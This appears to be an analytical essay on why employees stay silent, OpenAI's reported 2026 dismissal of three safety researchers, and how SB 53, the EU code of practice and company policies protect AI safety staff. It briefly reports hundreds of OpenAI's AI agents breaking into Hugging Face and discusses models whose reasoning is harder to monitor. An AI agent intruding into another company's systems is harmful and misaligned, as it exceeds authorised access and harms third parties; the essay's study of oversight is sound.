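Most employees seem to have kept quiet about something important at work. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 of them for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85 per cent could recall a time when they had felt unable to raise a concern with their boss. Thirty per cent feared looking like a troublemaker or otherwise making a bad impression, which was the most common reason. A quarter thought speaking up would be futile, and slightly fewer feared punishment. The sample was small and not random, so the percentages are rough.

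People also censor themselves because of general beliefs about work that they may never have tested. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson described several of these beliefs, including that you need solid data or a solution before you speak, that you shouldn't bypass your boss, and that speaking up harms your career. An adviser who holds the first belief will withhold a concern until she has data or a solution, even if the chair requires neither.

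Edmondson had earlier popularised the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks such as admitting a mistake or disagreeing. A meta-analysis by Lance Frazier and colleagues, *Psychological Safety* (2017), combined 136 samples totalling more than 22,000 people. It found a correlation of about 0.5 between psychological safety and information sharing, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is strong for research of this kind, but it leaves about three-quarters of the variation in information sharing unexplained (1 − 0.5² = 0.75).

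Leaders may be able to reduce the effect of rank. In *Making It Safe* (2006), Ingrid Nembhard and Edmondson surveyed staff in 23 newborn intensive care units. Doctors felt safer speaking up than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists, but rank mattered less in units where the leading doctors invited and appreciated others' contributions.

Feeling safe is not always enough to make people speak up. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021), a review of many studies, found that how often people spoke up was more closely related to their belief that they could make a difference than to psychological safety, which was more closely related to whether they withheld concerns. A company that protects its advisers but never changes a launch on their advice may therefore still hear few concerns.

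Most of this research relies on questionnaires that measure feeling safe and speaking up at the same time, often with the same person reporting both. Feeling safe may lead people to speak up, but having their suggestions well received may also make people feel safe. Stated intentions are also a poor guide to behavior. A meta-analysis of 26 samples by Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran (2005) found that personal and workplace characteristics predicted the intention to report wrongdoing better than they predicted actual reporting. Hardly any of the people in these studies could have delayed a product worth billions of dollars.

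Research on retaliation has a different weakness in that it mostly starts from cases that became public. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied large American corporate frauds. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or been given significantly different duties. Such a sample leaves out employees who quietly reported a problem and saw it fixed.

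The same caution applies to a figure cited by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders at AI companies. In research by Kohn and colleagues, people who had reported internally accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and AIWI suggests that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation. But if about 90 per cent of all whistleblowers report internally first, they would account for about that share of cases even if internal and external reports were equally risky.

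### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In September 2026 OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, to unlock their personal phones. OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

The company was looking for the source of a news story claiming that a new technique in the design of its model Astra made the model more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the investigation. By Balesni's account, the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, of passing the information to the press, and wanted to see the researchers' chats with him on the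 messaging app Signal. Greenblatt denies being the source.

The three had raised different concerns, none of them about a particular launch. Balesni and others had proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of a July incident in which hundreds of the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

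On 8 October they published their letter to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee and the SAG. They wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had "made our former colleagues afraid to speak", as quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

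OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it wrote in the statement, which Financial Express reproduced. It also agreed with the letter that preserving the ability to monitor frontier models requires commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

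#### What the two sides agree and disagree about

Neither side disputes that the three researchers had openly criticised OpenAI on safety, or that some of them had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt. The company praised their criticism. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak considers disappearing messages a basic security practice. They protect the contents of a stolen phone, but also make it impossible to check afterwards what somebody sent.

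The main dispute is about whether the researchers mishandled sensitive information and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. They also received different explanations, by their own accounts:

- Korbak heard that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. Talking to METR was his job, he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) quotes.
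- Balesni heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt and removed company secrets from the proposal he shared.
- Wang heard that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's e-mail. She says that she had asked the company to remove her access long before, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once.

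OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI has not published evidence for these claims.

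The dismissed employees' outspoken criticism of OpenAI is weaker evidence of retaliation than it may seem, because researchers who work closely with outside safety groups are probably more likely both to criticise the company in public and to break a rule on sharing information. OpenAI's silence about the details is also hard to interpret. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks most outside commentators believe the researchers, but he accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that there can be good legal, ethical and practical reasons for such silence.

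The dismissed researchers say they heard from people still at OpenAI that colleagues are afraid. The researchers have an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. Still, the claim is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons for dismissing them. Colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which behaviour to avoid, so some may stop talking to outsiders, and some may stop objecting too.

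#### What has emerged since

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They asked what information the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November. Any specific answer would be more useful evidence than either side's public statements so far.

Their letter also described an earlier warning, citing the New York Times. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. If this is accurate, fear did not stop the two employees from speaking, but they had reason to conclude that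 it was futile.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. This partly answers the fear that it would use the dismissals to justify abandoning outside review. However, Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, says Apollo disclosed that assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them and whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

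Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These rules are clearer than the ones the three researchers complained about, but an adviser whom OpenAI hasn't approved can't raise a doubt through the assessors without the company knowing.

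California's attorney general sued OpenAI on the same day over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). The case could produce documents or testimony about how managers treated internal warnings. But because it concerns the security of OpenAI's tests, it may never establish why the company dismissed the researchers.

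### The non-disparagement dispute of 2024

In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to disparage the company, and that those who refused could lose valuable shares. Daniel Kokotajlo had given up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After criticism of the agreements, OpenAI said it would release former employees from them.

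In June, current and former employees of AI companies published a "Right to Warn" letter calling for an end to such agreements, an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk, and a ban on retaliation, TechRepublic reported. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed it, credited the company for the change but warned that people might still fear being "fired and sued for damages", as quoted in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley took up a separate complaint from whistleblowers, who alleged that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that he was concerned the agreements might be keeping employees from making legally protected disclosures to regulators.

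### Four protections and one lawful release

Current protections deal more with companies breaking rules than with companies taking too much risk. Suppose the biosecurity adviser thinks there is a one-in-200 chance that a new model will help someone kill hundreds of people. The company has broken no law, has run every test its policy requires and has decided to accept the risk. She tells the chief executive that the release should not go ahead, and she loses her job a month later.

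#### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that probably includes the biosecurity adviser. Developers may not retaliate against them for disclosing information to a manager, to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, to a federal authority or to the state's attorney general. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

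The second ground doesn't require a violation, so SB 53 could protect her even though the release is lawful. Her position is strongest if she disputes the evidence, for example because she has seen signs of practical laboratory help that the report omits. If she and the chief executive agree that the chance is one in 200 and disagree only about whether that is acceptable, a court would have to decide whether it is a substantial danger. The court might also have to decide whether she disclosed information or only gave an opinion about facts everyone already knew.

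If she sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard matters in a case like OpenAI's, where the employer cites a different reason. But the law doesn't list outside safety groups among the people she may tell. Korbak's internal warnings might qualify for protection, but messages to METR or Greenblatt probably would not.

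Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous reporting channel and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. A quarterly schedule is too slow for an objection to a launch that is a week away.

#### The European code of practice

The European code of practice comes closest to describing what the biosecurity adviser needs. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. The code lists several signs of such a culture, including that staff can challenge decisions about systemic risk and that risk assessors have enough independence and the right incentives. It also suggests anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, which could test the claim that OpenAI's employees are afraid.

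These indicators are examples, however, and the company can choose among them. One is that the company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. The adviser told only the chief executive, so she would have to rely on the vaguer provisions about challenge and independence. European regulators could ask the company about its culture, but the code gives her no claim for losing her job.

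#### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

In March 2026, Anthropic published a noncompliance and anti-retaliation policy that lets people report suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy without fear of punishment. Anthropic doesn't present it as a complete whistleblowing policy and leaves other misconduct to policies it had not published, according to AIWI, whose analysis may refer to an earlier version. People can report anonymously through an outside system. The reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves Risk Reports, so a complaint about an approval may go to one of the people who gave it.

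The biosecurity adviser can't use the policy because she has no violation to report. She could have used it if Anthropic had skipped a required analysis, even if skipping it made no difference to the risk.

#### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI's policy seems broader. Its table of contents lists separate procedures for AI safety concerns and potential misconduct, so an employee can apparently raise a safety concern without accusing anyone of breaking a rule. OpenAI says the policy protects the right to raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policies, and expressly prohibits retaliation. Employees may also report to government agencies, and they have had an anonymous hotline since April 2024. The earlier version, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), also let them go to their manager, human resources or any member of the legal team.

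The wording of this policy covers the biosecurity adviser's objection, but she may be unable to enforce the company's promise not to retaliate. AIWI warns that internal policies usually create no legally enforceable rights, because American employment contracts commonly let the employer dismiss people at will. OpenAI investigated the three researchers, dismissed them and then declared that its decision was not retaliation. An adviser who disputes such a finding needs someone outside the company's management to review it.

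People who compare these policies know the distinction between violations and judgments. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies, lists violations of a company's safety framework separately from credible safety concerns that may not violate any specific policy. The table applies the distinction to the biosecurity adviser.

| Protection | If the company broke a rule | If the release is lawful and follows policy |
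|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Protected if she reasonably believes that the company violated the law | Possibly protected, if she reasonably believes that the danger is specific and substantial |
| EU code of practice | The code discourages retaliation for reports to the authorities | The code encourages challenge, but she has no personal claim |
| Anthropic's noncompliance policy | Protected for suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Not covered |
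| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Covered as potential misconduct | Apparently covered as an AI safety concern, but hard to enforce |

All four deal with punishment for something the adviser said, and none clearly covers a chief executive who lets the adviser's committee term expire, sends her fewer documents or appoints more agreeable colleagues next time.

### Confidentiality, security and the employer's case

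An AI company has good reasons to control what its safety staff share. Leaked design details could help competitors catch up, and stolen weights could let someone run a dangerous model without its safeguards. Weeks before the report on the dismissals, police arrested a man for allegedly bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal. Other companies set similar limits. When Anthropic gave METR staff access much like that of its own employees, it excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks, Hindustan Times reported.

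A company must also be able to dismiss a dissenter for a reason unrelated to her dissent. Otherwise, an employee who expected to lose her job could protect herself by filing an objection. The company may also owe a dismissed employee some privacy about the reasons, and publishing the details of a leak could make the leak worse.

But outsiders then have to take the company's word for it. Writing about the firings at OpenAI, Beatrice Nolan said that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents (*OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, 2026).

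European data protection law protects an adviser's judgment without making her impossible to dismiss. Many organisations in the EU must appoint a data protection officer, who advises on how they handle personal data. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the organisation may not dismiss or penalise her for doing her job. Official guidance gives the example of an officer who considers a use of data risky and recommends a formal assessment. Management may reject her advice but may not dismiss her for giving it. It can still dismiss her for theft or other serious misconduct.

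A release committee could adopt the same rule. The biosecurity adviser would not have to show that anyone broke the law, that her risk estimate was right or that the danger was substantial, because giving her opinion of the release is part of her job. The company could still overrule her.

Such a rule also needs someone who can tell a genuine security case from a pretext. Before dismissing an adviser or ending her term early, the company could give her the reasons in writing and show the evidence in confidence to a reviewer chosen by the board. The reviewer would ask whether the company had treated, or would treat, a supporter of the launch the same way for the same conduct. If OpenAI had used this procedure in September 2026, it could have kept its secrets and still given the remaining staff a better reason to believe its account.
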